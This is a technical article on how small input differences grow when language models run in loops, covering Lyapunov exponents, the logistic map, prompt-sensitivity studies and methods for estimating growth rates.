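# How small input changes grow when language models are used repeatedly

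## Repeated use of a language model as a dynamical system

A language model is a program that takes a text and returns, for every fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that this fragment comes next. A single prediction is of little use, so people run the program repeatedly on its own output. A chatbot adds a fragment to its answer, then processes the whole text again to add the next. An editing tool rewrites a draft and then rewrites the result. Models that share a task take each other's messages as input. These are all examples of iterated use, in which some of the output becomes part of a later input. A small difference at the start, such as one changed word or a rounding error in the arithmetic, can therefore affect later passes. It may disappear on the first pass, or it may grow until two runs that began almost alike have hardly a sentence in common.

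A dynamical system is a process in which a rule computes each state from the one before. Mathematicians have studied small differences in such systems since the late nineteenth century. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found an extreme case in a model of air currents with only three variables, where forecasts failed after a limited time no matter how precisely the starting state was measured. The field's terms can also be applied to language models, but they fit less well.

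### From a text to the next token

The fragments are tokens, usually words or pieces of words such as "ing". GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use because it runs on a laptop, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers fixed in training. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. The lists between the layers are called hidden states. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

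A formula known as the softmax turns logits into the next-token distribution. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature, a number that the user sets. Suppose two tokens lead the field and their logits differ by 0.1. At T = 1 the leader beats its rival by 52.5% to 47.5%, leaving all other tokens aside. At T = 0.1 the split is 73 to 27, and as T goes to zero the leader takes everything. Always taking the leader is greedy decoding, and the distance of 0.1 is the logit gap. Under greedy decoding the size of the gap has no effect on the choice, only its sign does, so a tiny change of input that pushes the gap from slightly positive to slightly negative replaces one word by another.

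The text that the model reads at a given step is its context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. Unlike training, repeated use does not change the model's parameters.

### What goes back in

The state of a dynamical system is all the information needed at one step to compute the next. When a language model is used repeatedly, what the state includes depends on what is fed back into the model.

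In ordinary generation, the program appends each new token to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a survey that relates concepts in mechanics to those in machine learning, takes the whole context as the state. Because the context grows by one token per step, the system never returns to an earlier state. A model that writes the same sentence forever repeats a cycle only if the state is defined as the last few tokens. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tried using the newest hidden state of a small reasoning model, since the next token comes directly from it. They found that distances between single hidden states were often noisy and tracked differences in meaning poorly, so they used windows of several tokens instead. They compare language models to delay systems, whose next step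 depends on a stretch of the past.

If the program rereads only a fixed number of recent tokens, it can return to an earlier state. Under greedy decoding it eventually must, because a finite vocabulary can fill a finite window in only finitely many ways. For GPT-2, with its window of 1,024 tokens, the number of ways has more than 4,800 digits, so this guarantee has no practical value.

A second family of loops feeds a whole text back into the model. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) writes such a loop as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text after t rounds and F puts the text into a prompt such as "Rewrite the following" and runs the model on it. The text is the entire state if the model keeps no memory between rounds. Each round includes a full run of ordinary generation, perhaps hundreds of token steps, so the token loop runs inside the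 text loop. The sampling settings are also part of F, so changing the temperature changes the system. F may also chain several calls, such as one to draft, one to criticize and one to revise. To follow the text through the rounds, Tacheny uses a separate program, a sentence encoder, to turn each version into a vector. Two different texts can have nearly the same vector and still develop differently, because the next round starts from the text, not the vector.

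A model's output can also be fed back without being turned into text. Instead of choosing a token, the program can average the embeddings of all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and use this average, called a soft token, as the next input. If "cat" has a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the soft token lies on the line between their embeddings, somewhat nearer to "cat". Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studies the simplest version of this loop, in which the prompt stays fixed and each new soft token replaces the previous one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, the state is a list of 896 numbers, and the same rule updates it at every step. As the temperature approaches zero, this loop becomes greedy decoding with only the prompt and one token as input, whereas a chatbot's input includes its whole answer so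 far.

Other designs return a hidden state as the next input without mapping it to the vocabulary. A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times to the hidden states before it produces a token, so its state consists of the hidden states at all positions. All of these designs are loops over continuous numbers, but Jones warns that their update rules differ, and so do the conditions under which a small difference grows. A finding about soft tokens therefore can't be assumed to hold for looped transformers.

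When models exchange messages, the state consists of every participant's context, whose turn it is, and any files or other records the participants can change, because one participant's context is not enough to compute what happens next.

### Orbits, cycles and attractors

A map is a rule that gives the next state for each current state, and an orbit is the sequence of states it produces from a given start. The logistic map, x → r·x(1 − x), where x is a number between 0 and 1 and r is a chosen constant, shows most of the ways an orbit can behave.

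With r = 2, an orbit that starts at 0.1 goes through 0.18, 0.295, 0.416 and 0.486 and approaches 0.5. The rule maps 0.5 to itself, so 0.5 is a fixed point. It is also an attractor, a state or set of states towards which many starting points move. Its basin, the set of starting points that end there, is every number strictly between 0 and 1. With r = 3.2, almost every orbit ends up alternating between 0.513 and 0.799, a cycle of length two. A paraphrasing loop has a fixed point if it returns some text word for word, and a cycle of length two if it turns each of two wordings into the other.

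A fixed point attracts nearby orbits if the slope of the map there is between −1 and 1. The slope is the factor by which one step multiplies a very small difference. When the state is a list of numbers, the Jacobian matrix replaces the slope. It contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number, and the fixed point attracts if all the matrix's eigenvalues have a magnitude below one. The idea must be adapted for tokens, because text cannot change by an infinitely small amount.

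### From a millionth to order one in twenty steps

When r = 4, the orbits of the logistic map neither settle nor repeat, except from special starting points. The table shows two orbits that start one millionth apart.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
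| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.997 | 0.171 | 0.826 |
| 30 | 0.950 | 0.777 | 0.173 |

The two orbits differ only slightly for the first fifteen steps, but by the twentieth they are at opposite ends of the interval.

Substituting x = sin²(a), where a is an angle, gives the growth rate. Then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²(a) cos²(a) = sin²(2a), so each step of the map doubles the angle, and with it the difference between two angles. The difference in x shrinks where x lies between 0.375 and 0.625, because the slope there is below one in magnitude, and almost quadruples near the ends of the interval. On average, the logarithm of this difference grows by ln 2, about 0.693, per step. This average is the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A small initial difference δ becomes about δ·exp(λn) after n steps, and it reaches order one when n is about ln(1/δ)/λ. For an initial difference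 of one millionth, that is 13.8/0.693, or about 20 steps.

In *Lyapunov exponents*, a note to his book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes the same quantity as the number of new digits that a small change affects at each step. For this map, that is one binary digit per step. Making the initial error a thousand times smaller therefore requires three more decimal digits of precision but extends the forecast by only about ten steps.

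After step 20, the difference has saturated and the formula no longer applies. Both orbits must stay between 0 and 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, and it goes up and down without a trend. Fitting a growth rate to the whole table, including the saturated part, gives a value that is too low.

A state made up of many numbers has as many Lyapunov exponents as numbers, one for each independent direction in which two runs can differ. The largest exponent usually determines whether a small difference grows and how fast, because a random small difference nearly always has some component in the fastest-growing direction.

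### When growth is chaos

A small difference can shrink, persist or grow. In a chain of paraphrases, a doubled space may disappear in the first rewrite. A changed surname may survive every rewrite without altering anything else. A changed verb may alter the meaning of the second sentence, and that of the third even more. A negative exponent corresponds to shrinking and a positive one to exponential growth. An exponent of zero allows a difference to persist or to grow more slowly than exponentially. *Defining Chaos* (Hunt and Ott, 2015) discusses a map with this slower growth, in which one angle advances by a constant amount and a second angle advances by the value of the first. Two orbits that differ in the first angle move apart by the same amount at every step. They eventually separate, but forecasting is far easier than under exponential growth, because halving the initial error doubles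 the time that a forecast lasts.

Chaos usually means bounded, non-repeating behaviour of a deterministic system in which small differences grow exponentially on average. A positive exponent means only that differences grow this way. The map x → 2x has an exponent of ln 2, the same as the logistic map at r = 4, but its orbits go to infinity. The logistic map at r = 4 also has a fixed point at x = 0, where the slope is 4. The exponent there is ln 4, twice that of the surrounding chaotic orbits, but an orbit that starts at the fixed point never moves. Hunt and Ott therefore object to defining chaos by the exponent alone, since a repelling fixed point could not reasonably count as chaotic. They propose subtracting the rate at which orbits leave a region from the rate at which the map stretches volumes inside it, which gives zero at a repelling fixed point. They acknowledge that no definition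 of chaos is generally accepted, but consider a positive exponent a good working criterion for an attractor in the ordinary sense, one that draws in everything close to it.

Experiments with language models are also finite, so they may not show a run's long-term behavior. A run can wander for a thousand steps while differences grow, and then fall into a cycle. Jones took a random sample of settings at which the soft-token loop had passed a finite test for chaos and continued the runs to 100,000 steps. The chaos lasted in 74% of them, so about a quarter had passed the shorter test without staying chaotic.

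For ordinary text generation, even the exponent is uncertain. Farid lists it as not yet measured. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distance between runs, but the fits were generally poor because the distance tends to jump when the two runs' tokens first differ. This is a reason to read "chaos" in papers about generated text as a claim about sensitivity, unless the paper also shows boundedness, the absence of repetition and a growth rate.

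### Sensitivity, drift and chance

Testing for sensitivity requires comparing two runs that are identical except for one small, known difference. Jaca and colleagues, for instance, add a random vector of fixed, very small length to the embeddings of a prompt, then run the original and altered versions under greedy decoding.

Drift is how far a single run moves from its starting point. Tacheny measures it by comparing each text with the previous one and with the first one, and sorts loops into those that settle, those that alternate and those that keep wandering. None of these categories determines whether a loop is sensitive to small changes in its input. Testing that requires a second run with a slightly different start, because a loop can drift far without being sensitive. In the logistic map with r = 2, for example, orbits from 0.1 and 0.2 both move to 0.5, so the gap between them closes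 even though each has drifted a long way. Similarly, a loop that adds a sentence to a story in every round drifts without limit, but changing a word in the opening may never cause any other differences.

Random sampling is the third cause of divergence between runs. At any temperature above zero, the program draws each token at random, so two runs from the same prompt will usually diverge within a few sentences. If an experimenter changes a word in the prompt and samples one continuation from each version, they can't tell whether the change caused any difference between the texts. Greedy decoding removes this problem, apart from rounding errors in the hardware. Another solution is to use common random numbers, which means using the same random number in both runs at each step. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths are the token probabilities, then picks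 the token whose segment contains the random number. Both runs pick the same token for as long as their distributions nearly agree, so chance alone cannot separate them. Hunt and Ott take a similar approach to systems under random outside influence. They hold one sequence of random inputs fixed and ask whether the system's response to it is chaotic.

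## What a small change of text is, and how far one call responds to it

The textbook definition of the Lyapunov exponent contains two limits. The starting difference δ₀ shrinks towards zero, and only then does the number of steps n go to infinity:

λ = lim(n→∞) lim(δ₀→0) (1/n) · ln(δₙ/δ₀).

The order of the limits matters because an arbitrarily small starting difference never has time to saturate. The inner limit, which shrinks that difference to zero, can't be taken for text. The smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes one token, and no text lies halfway between "the cat" and "the dog".

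Suppose we measure the difference between two texts by counting the positions where their tokens differ. For two different texts of 100 tokens, this count starts at 1 or more and cannot exceed 100. Its logarithm can therefore rise by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is fewer than seven doublings. This total divided by n goes to zero as n grows. The same is true if the texts get longer, because the difference after n new tokens is at most 100 + n, and ln(100 + n)/n also goes to zero. Under the strict definition, then, a loop that reads and writes tokens cannot have a positive exponent if the difference is a count of tokens. Experimenters can only measure growth over a limited number of steps, before the difference fills the text.

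### Finite memory and forced repetition

A greedy loop with a fixed window has finitely many states, so it must eventually return to one of them and then repeat the same sequence of tokens forever. Such a loop is never chaotic in the strict sense, because chaos requires behaviour that doesn't repeat.

A run can go on for a very long time before it repeats a state. If each of M states had a fixed successor chosen at random, the first repeat would come after about √(πM/2) steps on average. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a window of only four tokens, M is about 6 × 10^18, so the expected wait is about three billion tokens. A trained model's successors are not chosen at random, and it may start to repeat much sooner, but we can't estimate when by counting states. If the context keeps growing, no state recurs, so the text need not become periodic.

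Computer simulations of ordinary chaotic systems also repeat eventually, since a computer stores numbers with finitely many digits. *Spatial discretizations of generic dynamical systems* (2016) illustrates this with the cat map, a chaotic rule that stretches a square picture, cuts it and reassembles the pieces. On a grid of 610 × 610 points, the original picture returns after 60 steps, whereas a typical shuffle of that many points would take around 10^35 steps. The short period comes from the grid's arithmetic. Eventual repetition is weak evidence against sensitivity, because a finite system can amplify small differences for a long time before it repeats.

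### Exponents for discrete systems

Mathematicians have tried to define chaos for systems without small differences between states. *Discrete Dynamical Systems Embedded in Cantor Sets*, which deals with networks of N on-off variables with 2^N possible states, reports no definite agreement on a definition for such systems.

Kocarev, Szczepanski and colleagues (2006), in *Discrete Chaos*, propose an exponent for a rule that permutes M points on a grid. They measure how far apart the rule sends each pair of neighbouring points, then average the logarithms of these distances. For example, one such rule doubles a whole number and keeps the remainder after division by M, where M is odd. It sends every pair of neighbours to points two apart, except the pair where the remainder wraps around, which ends up M − 2 apart. The average is 0.732 for M = 101 and 0.694 for M = 10,001, and it approaches ln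 2, or about 0.693, the exponent of the continuous doubling map. The system counts as chaotic in the discrete sense if the average tends to a positive number as M grows.

This works because a finer grid approximates a smooth rule more closely. A vocabulary can't be refined in the same way, because adding tokens does not bring "cat" any closer to "dog". Token numbers are also in an arbitrary order, so the definition would also need a choice of which tokens count as neighbours.

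Damage spreading is an older idea that carries over to language models more easily, because it needs no infinitesimal difference, only two runs and a count of where they differ. In 1986 Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau analysed random Boolean networks, in which each of many on-off units reads K others and switches according to its own random table. If one unit is flipped, K units read it on average, and each of them changes with probability one half, so the altered network differs from the original in about K/2 units at the next step. These differences, called damage, tend to die out when K is below 2 and to spread when K is above 2. Differing tokens can be counted in the same way, though a language model has no fixed K that would predict the result.

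A finite difference can also behave differently from an infinitesimal one. Bagnoli and Rechtman (2007), in *Chaos and synchronization in discrete systems*, point out that a finite difference may spread in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a local rule. Physicists have also found chains of coupled maps that behave irregularly although their largest exponent is negative, which they call stable chaos. The irregular behavior eventually ends, but its duration grows exponentially with the size of the system. A similar mismatch can occur in greedy decoding, because a change too small to affect which token has the highest logit at any step leaves the text the same, while a slightly larger one replaces a word.

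### Fifteen million neighbours of one prompt

Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token in a prompt can be replaced with 151,935 others. A 100-token prompt therefore has about 15 million neighbours that differ by one substitution. Two substitutions can fall on 4,950 pairs of positions, with 151,935² ways to fill each pair, which gives about 1.1 × 10^14 texts. Insertions and deletions add more.

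Nobody tests all 15 million one-token neighbours, and a random sample can easily miss the ones that change the model's answer. Suppose that 1,000 of them reverse it. A random sample of 1,000 neighbours then has a 94% chance of containing none of those. Finding no reversals in such a sample is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with some 45,000 substitutions that reverse the answer. Most of the sample will also be gibberish, since few of the 151,935 alternative tokens fit any given place in a sentence, so the average response to random substitutions is mostly the response to damaged text.

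In a smooth system, a single small random change is usually enough to reveal the fastest growth, but testing one token substitution in a text doesn't show how the model responds to others. For example, replacing "cat" with "dog" at position 7 reveals very little about the effect of putting "not" at position 40.

A worst-case search has to look for that "not" deliberately. At 1,000 calls per second, trying every one-token substitution takes a little over four hours, which is feasible for a single prompt on a small model. Trying every pair takes about 3,600 years. A faster method uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two embeddings gives an estimated effect for every substitution at once, and the searcher tests only the most promising candidates. The estimate may be poor because the distance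 between two tokens' embeddings is not small, so the search may miss the worst edit. The largest response it finds is therefore a lower bound on the largest possible response, while random sampling estimates an average.

### Near by one measure, far by another

The prompts "Which of these drugs is safe with alcohol?" and "Which of these drugs is unsafe with alcohol?" differ by two letters, so their edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, is very small. A sentence encoder will usually place them close together because they share a topic and nearly all their words. But their meanings are opposite, so a large response to this edit is correct, and a model that answers both with the same list has made a dangerous mistake. The answer should stay the same under a good paraphrase, even if nearly every word changes.

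The measured distance between two texts depends on whether it is counted in letters or tokens, and on how the texts are aligned. A one-letter misspelling can turn one token into three. Inserting "Please" at the start of a 100-token prompt gives an edit distance of one token, but comparing the two prompts position by position may show a difference almost everywhere. Anyone who measures damage spreading in text therefore has to decide whether to realign the texts first.

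Embedding distance avoids the alignment problem but depends on the encoder. In *Geometric and Topological Structure of LLM Responses under Prompt Variations*, Symonov, Palagin and Symonov call the choice of a natural distance between texts a non-trivial problem and use distances between embeddings instead. Jaca and colleagues likewise find no canonical distance in semantic space and use several. Sameness of meaning is closest to what a user cares about, but a human or another model has to judge it, and the result is usually a yes or no, which can't be used to compute a growth rate. A statement that a small change had a large effect is therefore incomplete without the distance used to measure each.

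### Substitutes for the smallest edit

Researchers can test only some of the possible changes, and most often they use sets of paraphrases. Paraphrases resemble the changes users make, and they keep the correct answer fixed, so any change in correctness is unwanted. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) supplies a dataset of slightly modified prompts and a task of predicting which of them a model will answer correctly. However, twelve paraphrases are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and they are often written by another language model, which favors certain phrasings. Each additional variant also requires more calls. The price of commercial models limited *ProSA* (2024) to three variants on two of its tests.

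Changes of format keep the words but alter spacing, punctuation, option labels or the order of the parts, which isolates features that should carry no meaning. In 2023 Sclar and colleagues measured how far formatting alone moved accuracy, using a method they named FormatSpread. By 2024 experiments on text classification had shown that one space at the end of a prompt could change a model's answer. Symonov and colleagues found that rewording mainly shifted the responses as a group in embedding space, whereas structural changes, such as rearranged instructions or added formatting, split them into separate groups. Format changes have no natural size, so it is unclear whether a missing colon is a larger perturbation than an extra line break.

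Jaca and colleagues perturb embeddings instead of text because noise added to embeddings has a measurable size. The experimenter can halve the noise repeatedly and check whether the response halves too, whereas edits to text can't be made arbitrarily small. But the noisy prompt may not correspond to any text. If the noise at each position is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other embedding, the original token is still the closest one, so converting the noisy prompt back to text gives the original prompt. The noise also moves every position slightly in a random direction, while a real edit moves one position a long way in a particular direction. Embedding noise is a good probe of the network's local response, but whether typed edits have similar effects has to be tested separately.

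### How far the next-token probabilities move

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) varied the template, the fixed wording around a question. They combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets and ran them on 11 models of up to four billion parameters from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They measured the response as the change in log π, the log probability of the correct option as the next token.

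Their explanation treats the rest of the network above some layer as a smooth function of the hidden state h. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function by its tangent, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality together give

|Δ log π| ≲ ‖∇ log π‖ · ‖Δh‖.

The response is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two prompts' hidden states. For Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, tested on ARC-Challenge, a dataset of science questions, this distance rose from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the product rose. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together through its first three stages. They conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning, whereas the classifier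 clusters its inputs.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to unit length, so only their directions count, but apparently measured the language models' distances on unscaled hidden states. If hidden states get longer with depth, the distances between them grow even when the angles stay the same. A high upper bound also allows a large response but does not guarantee one, and a linear approximation may be inaccurate over a distance as large as 70.

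They also ran the first prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the second prompt's, and continued. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the log probability of the correct answer differed between the two prompts by an average of 2.49 without this intervention, or a factor of 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three quarters of the way to 0.73, or a factor of about two. Replacing the states at every position would have made the outcomes identical, so the remaining difference presumably comes from positions that still held the first prompt's states. The experiment confirms that the difference travels through the hidden state, but hardly any other result was possible. It doesn't establish that dispersal makes these models sensitive.

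The comparison of edits is more useful for choosing perturbations. In most models and datasets, typing errors moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to typing errors breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. An edit that a reader barely notices can therefore move the hidden state further than one that replaces a whole word. Whether early or late edits to the template mattered more depended on the model family and size. The main text and the appendix contradict each other on whether synonyms or shifted token positions had the larger effect.

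Liu and Chu find that their bound correlates positively with PromptSensiScore, the measure from *ProSA*, within each model family. For each question, the score is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt leads to a correct answer and the other doesn't, and the final figure is the average over questions. Twelve templates make 66 pairs. If one template differs from the rest in whether its answer is correct, 11 pairs count and the score is 0.17. An even split between correct and wrong answers gives 36 pairs and a score of 0.55, the highest that 12 templates allow. The score doesn't count differences between wrong answers.

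They also report that templates explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the questions did, except in the two smaller GPT-2 models. Part of this variation may have no effect on the output, because a template that raises all logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged.

### A bound for chains of reasoning

A single call often produces more than an option letter. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so a difference in the prompt has many steps in which to act. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, model this as h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x), where x is a vector for the question, which stays fixed, and h_k is the hidden state after step k. They assume that one step multiplies a difference in h by at most γ and a difference in x by at most C. If the two versions of x differ by δ,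 the states after K steps differ by at most

(A·γ^K + C·(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest factor by which the first step responds. With γ below one, old differences fade while the altered question adds a new one at every step. The bound approaches C/(1 − γ) times ‖δ‖, which is not zero, so even an endless chain gives no guarantee that the effect disappears.

The formula also doesn't prove that longer chains reduce the effect, though Wang and colleagues read it that way. Both runs start from the same blank state, so the first step's response comes from x alone and A can't exceed C. The bound therefore rises with K. With A = C = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two, and approaches 2.

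The assumption about γ matters more for repeated use. If γ is below one, every step shrinks differences in the hidden state, so the assumption rules out exponential growth from the start. Wang and colleagues fitted γ to their data by treating the inequality as an equality, and got values from 0.014 to 0.896. But a fit to average behaviour can't establish a limit that holds for all pairs of states. Greedy decoding has no such limit, because the next input jumps wherever the logit gap changes sign.

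They collected between 11 and 29 prompts for each combination of model and dataset and generated answers at temperature zero. For each question, they computed the entropy of the answers, scaled so that 0 means all prompts produced the same answer and 1 means each produced a different one.

| Model | MATH | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.475 | 0.622 | 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 0.366 | 0.350 | 0.467 |
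| Llama-R1-8b | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.371 |
| Qwen3-8b | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.214 |

MATH contains competition problems, and the other two are sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Llama-R1-8b is a Llama model trained further on the output of a reasoning model, and Qwen3-8b ran in its reasoning mode. One deviating answer among the 13 prompts used for Qwen3-8b on MATH would give a fluctuation of 0.106, slightly more than its average. Fluctuation also fell as chains got longer and then levelled off. The bound doesn't predict the fall, so something else must cause it. Accuracy may be one cause, because prompts that all lead to the correct answer give the same answer, and Qwen3-8b solved 77% of the MATH problems against 14% for Llama2-7b.

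### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that many studies measured the scoring method along with the model. One common method compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and takes the highest, without having the model write an answer. If a template leads the model to begin with "The correct option is", the letters have low probabilities at that position and their ranking means little. Similarly, rigid matching of written answers can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

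They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, under greedy decoding, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, an open nine-billion-parameter model, ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates when its answers were read from letter probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The range reported with it, 0.17, can't be right for 12 values with such a small standard deviation; 0.017 would fit.) Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if every template ranks the models identically, from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, where the conventional scorer already recognized equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same result.

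This objection applies directly to Liu and Chu. They measure the probability that the next token is one particular option letter, but several of their templates neither ask for a letter nor end with "Answer:". Part of the factor of 12 may come from templates that would lead the model to begin its answer with some other word. Their models are also smaller and mostly older than those of Hua and colleagues, and some were not trained to follow instructions.

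But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a new template turns ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, accuracy is unchanged. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions overall, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge but only 52% for GPQA. The evidence supports their claim about benchmark scores better than their broader claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact.

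The judge is also too lenient for repeated use. It correctly treats "B" and "The answer is B, because copper conducts heat" as the same answer, and the difference is irrelevant to a benchmark. But a loop feeds the full text into the next call, where the mention of copper can affect the output.

### From one call to many

A large first response may still die out. In the logistic map with r = 2, orbits from 0.1 and 0.101 are twice as far apart after two steps. After five steps the gap is only 0.00003, because both orbits have reached the region around 0.5, where the map contracts. With r = 4, a small first response can grow. Orbits from 0.49 and 0.491 move 13 times closer in the first step, but by the third their gap is larger than at the start, and it keeps growing on average. In both cases, the final gap is the starting gap multiplied by one factor per step, and the factors after the first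 depend on where the orbits go.

The prompts in these experiments come from benchmarks and templates, but in a loop the model's input soon consists mostly of text it wrote itself. A typing error in a question may strongly affect the model's answer without appearing in it. Two prompts may also produce answers that differ by a single adjective, and the model may build on that difference in the next round.

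## Ways to estimate how fast a difference grows

The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which a small difference grows at each step. An experimenter has to estimate it from a finite run, using rounded numbers and a chosen measure of distance. Two methods, repeatedly resetting a second run to be close to the first and multiplying the Jacobians of the steps, require a continuous state, so they suit loops that feed back soft tokens or hidden states. Fitting a slope to the curve of distance over time and counting the tokens that differ between two runs also work on text.

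### Resetting a twin after every step

Two runs that differ slightly soon saturate if nobody intervenes. In 1980 Giancarlo Benettin and three co-authors described a method that avoids this. The experimenter starts a twin at a small distance ε from the original state, runs both for one step and notes the new distance d. The twin then moves back to distance ε, along the line that now joins the two states, and the procedure repeats. After n steps the estimate is

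λ ≈ (1/n) · Σ ln(d_k/ε),

where d_k is the distance after step k, before the reset. For the logistic map with r = 4, started at 0.3 with a twin one millionth away, the first five ratios d_k/ε are 1.60, 2.72, 0.30, 3.95 and 3.82. Their average logarithm is 0.60, and a longer run brings it close to 0.693. When the state has many numbers, the reset shortens the difference but keeps its direction, so after some steps it points mostly along the fastest-growing direction.

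Jones used this method on the soft-token loop with ε = 10⁻⁶, discarding the first 300 steps and averaging over the next 300. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if this average exceeded 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. The 300-step average is approximate. At settings that stayed chaotic, it differed from the 2,000-step average by a median of 0.02 to 0.03, and by at most 0.30.

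Rounding limits how small ε can be. Suppose that rounding shifts each run by a relative amount σ at every step. Two independent errors of size σ put the runs about √2·σ apart, however strongly the loop pulls them together. In Jones's simple model of this effect, the twin method gives about

max{λ, ln(√2·σ/ε)}.

If σ and ε are both 10⁻⁶, the estimated exponent is at least 0.35, even for a loop that settles into a cycle and has a true exponent of −1. A smaller ε makes the error worse, and at ε = 10⁻⁷ the estimate rises to 2.65. A true exponent doesn't depend on ε, so repeating the measurement with a different ε reveals the error. Double precision, with σ near 10⁻¹⁵, lowers the floor to about −20 for ε = 10⁻⁶, which is too low to distort the estimate.

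Jones ran into this error in early tests at 70 billion parameters, where a single normalization step in lower precision produced false positive exponents. The formula is only a heuristic, because rounding can also hide a separation or push a run into another basin. Jones also compared the estimates from the twins with those from exact derivatives at 448 settings, and they agreed to within 0.0041.

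The method has no equivalent for text. If two texts differ in eight tokens, an experimenter could undo seven of the differences, but the next measurement would then depend on which one remained.

### Multiplying the Jacobians

Derivatives make the finite offset unnecessary. By the chain rule, the derivative of n steps is the product of the Jacobians of the single steps, so

λ ≈ (1/n) · ln ‖J_n ··· J_2 J_1 v‖,

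where v is a starting direction of length one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B each Jacobian is a table of 896 by 896 numbers, but the program never has to build it, because automatic differentiation can compute the product of J and v directly. After each step the program adds the logarithm of the new length to a running total and rescales the vector to length one. It can also follow several vectors and make them perpendicular again after every step, which gives several exponents. Jones did this with four vectors at three chaotic settings. Each setting had one positive exponent and three strongly negative ones, so small differences grew in only one direction.

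The norm of a Jacobian is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction. Averaging the logarithms of the norms over all steps gives an upper bound on λ, but this bound can be far too high. For example, suppose every odd step multiplies one coordinate of the difference by 4 and the other by 0.1, and every even step does the reverse. Each Jacobian has norm 4, so the average logarithm is 1.39. But two steps together multiply both coordinates by 0.4, so every difference shrinks over time and λ is −0.46.

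The soft-token loop behaves in much the same way. In one of Jones's scans over temperature and steering strength (steering adds a fixed vector to the network's hidden states), the median single-step bound at chaotic settings was 2.98, which would mean twentyfold growth per step. The median measured exponent was 0.30, or growth by about a third. At periodic settings, where small differences die out, the median bound was 2.57. Because the bound was positive everywhere in the scan, its sign could not be used to distinguish chaotic settings from periodic ones.

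Multiplying k consecutive Jacobians before taking the norm corrects this, because shrinking in one step can then offset stretching in the previous one. Jones tested the correction in 24 settings.

| Block length | Median excess over the exponent, chaotic | Median excess, periodic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.72 | 2.86 |
| 8 steps | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 32 steps | 0.036 | 0.12 |

With blocks of one, two or four steps, the bound had the same sign as the exponent at 13 of the 24 settings, which is hardly better than guessing. With blocks of 16 steps, the signs matched at 22 settings. A single-step norm above one is therefore no evidence that differences grow over many steps.

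Multiplying derivatives doesn't work with greedy decoding. Small enough changes in the logits don't change the chosen token, so the derivative of its embedding is zero, except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. The product of these derivatives would indicate perfect contraction, even in a loop where changing one word leads to an entirely different text.

### Fitting a slope to the distance

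The simplest method is to run both twins and analyse the distance between them afterwards. If d(t) = d₀·exp(λt), a plot of ln d(t) against t is a straight line with slope λ. The experimenter fits a line to the part of the curve before it stops rising. In the earlier table of two logistic orbits, a line fitted to the values up to step 20 has the correct slope of 0.69. Including steps 25 and 30, after the distance has saturated, lowers the slope to 0.46.

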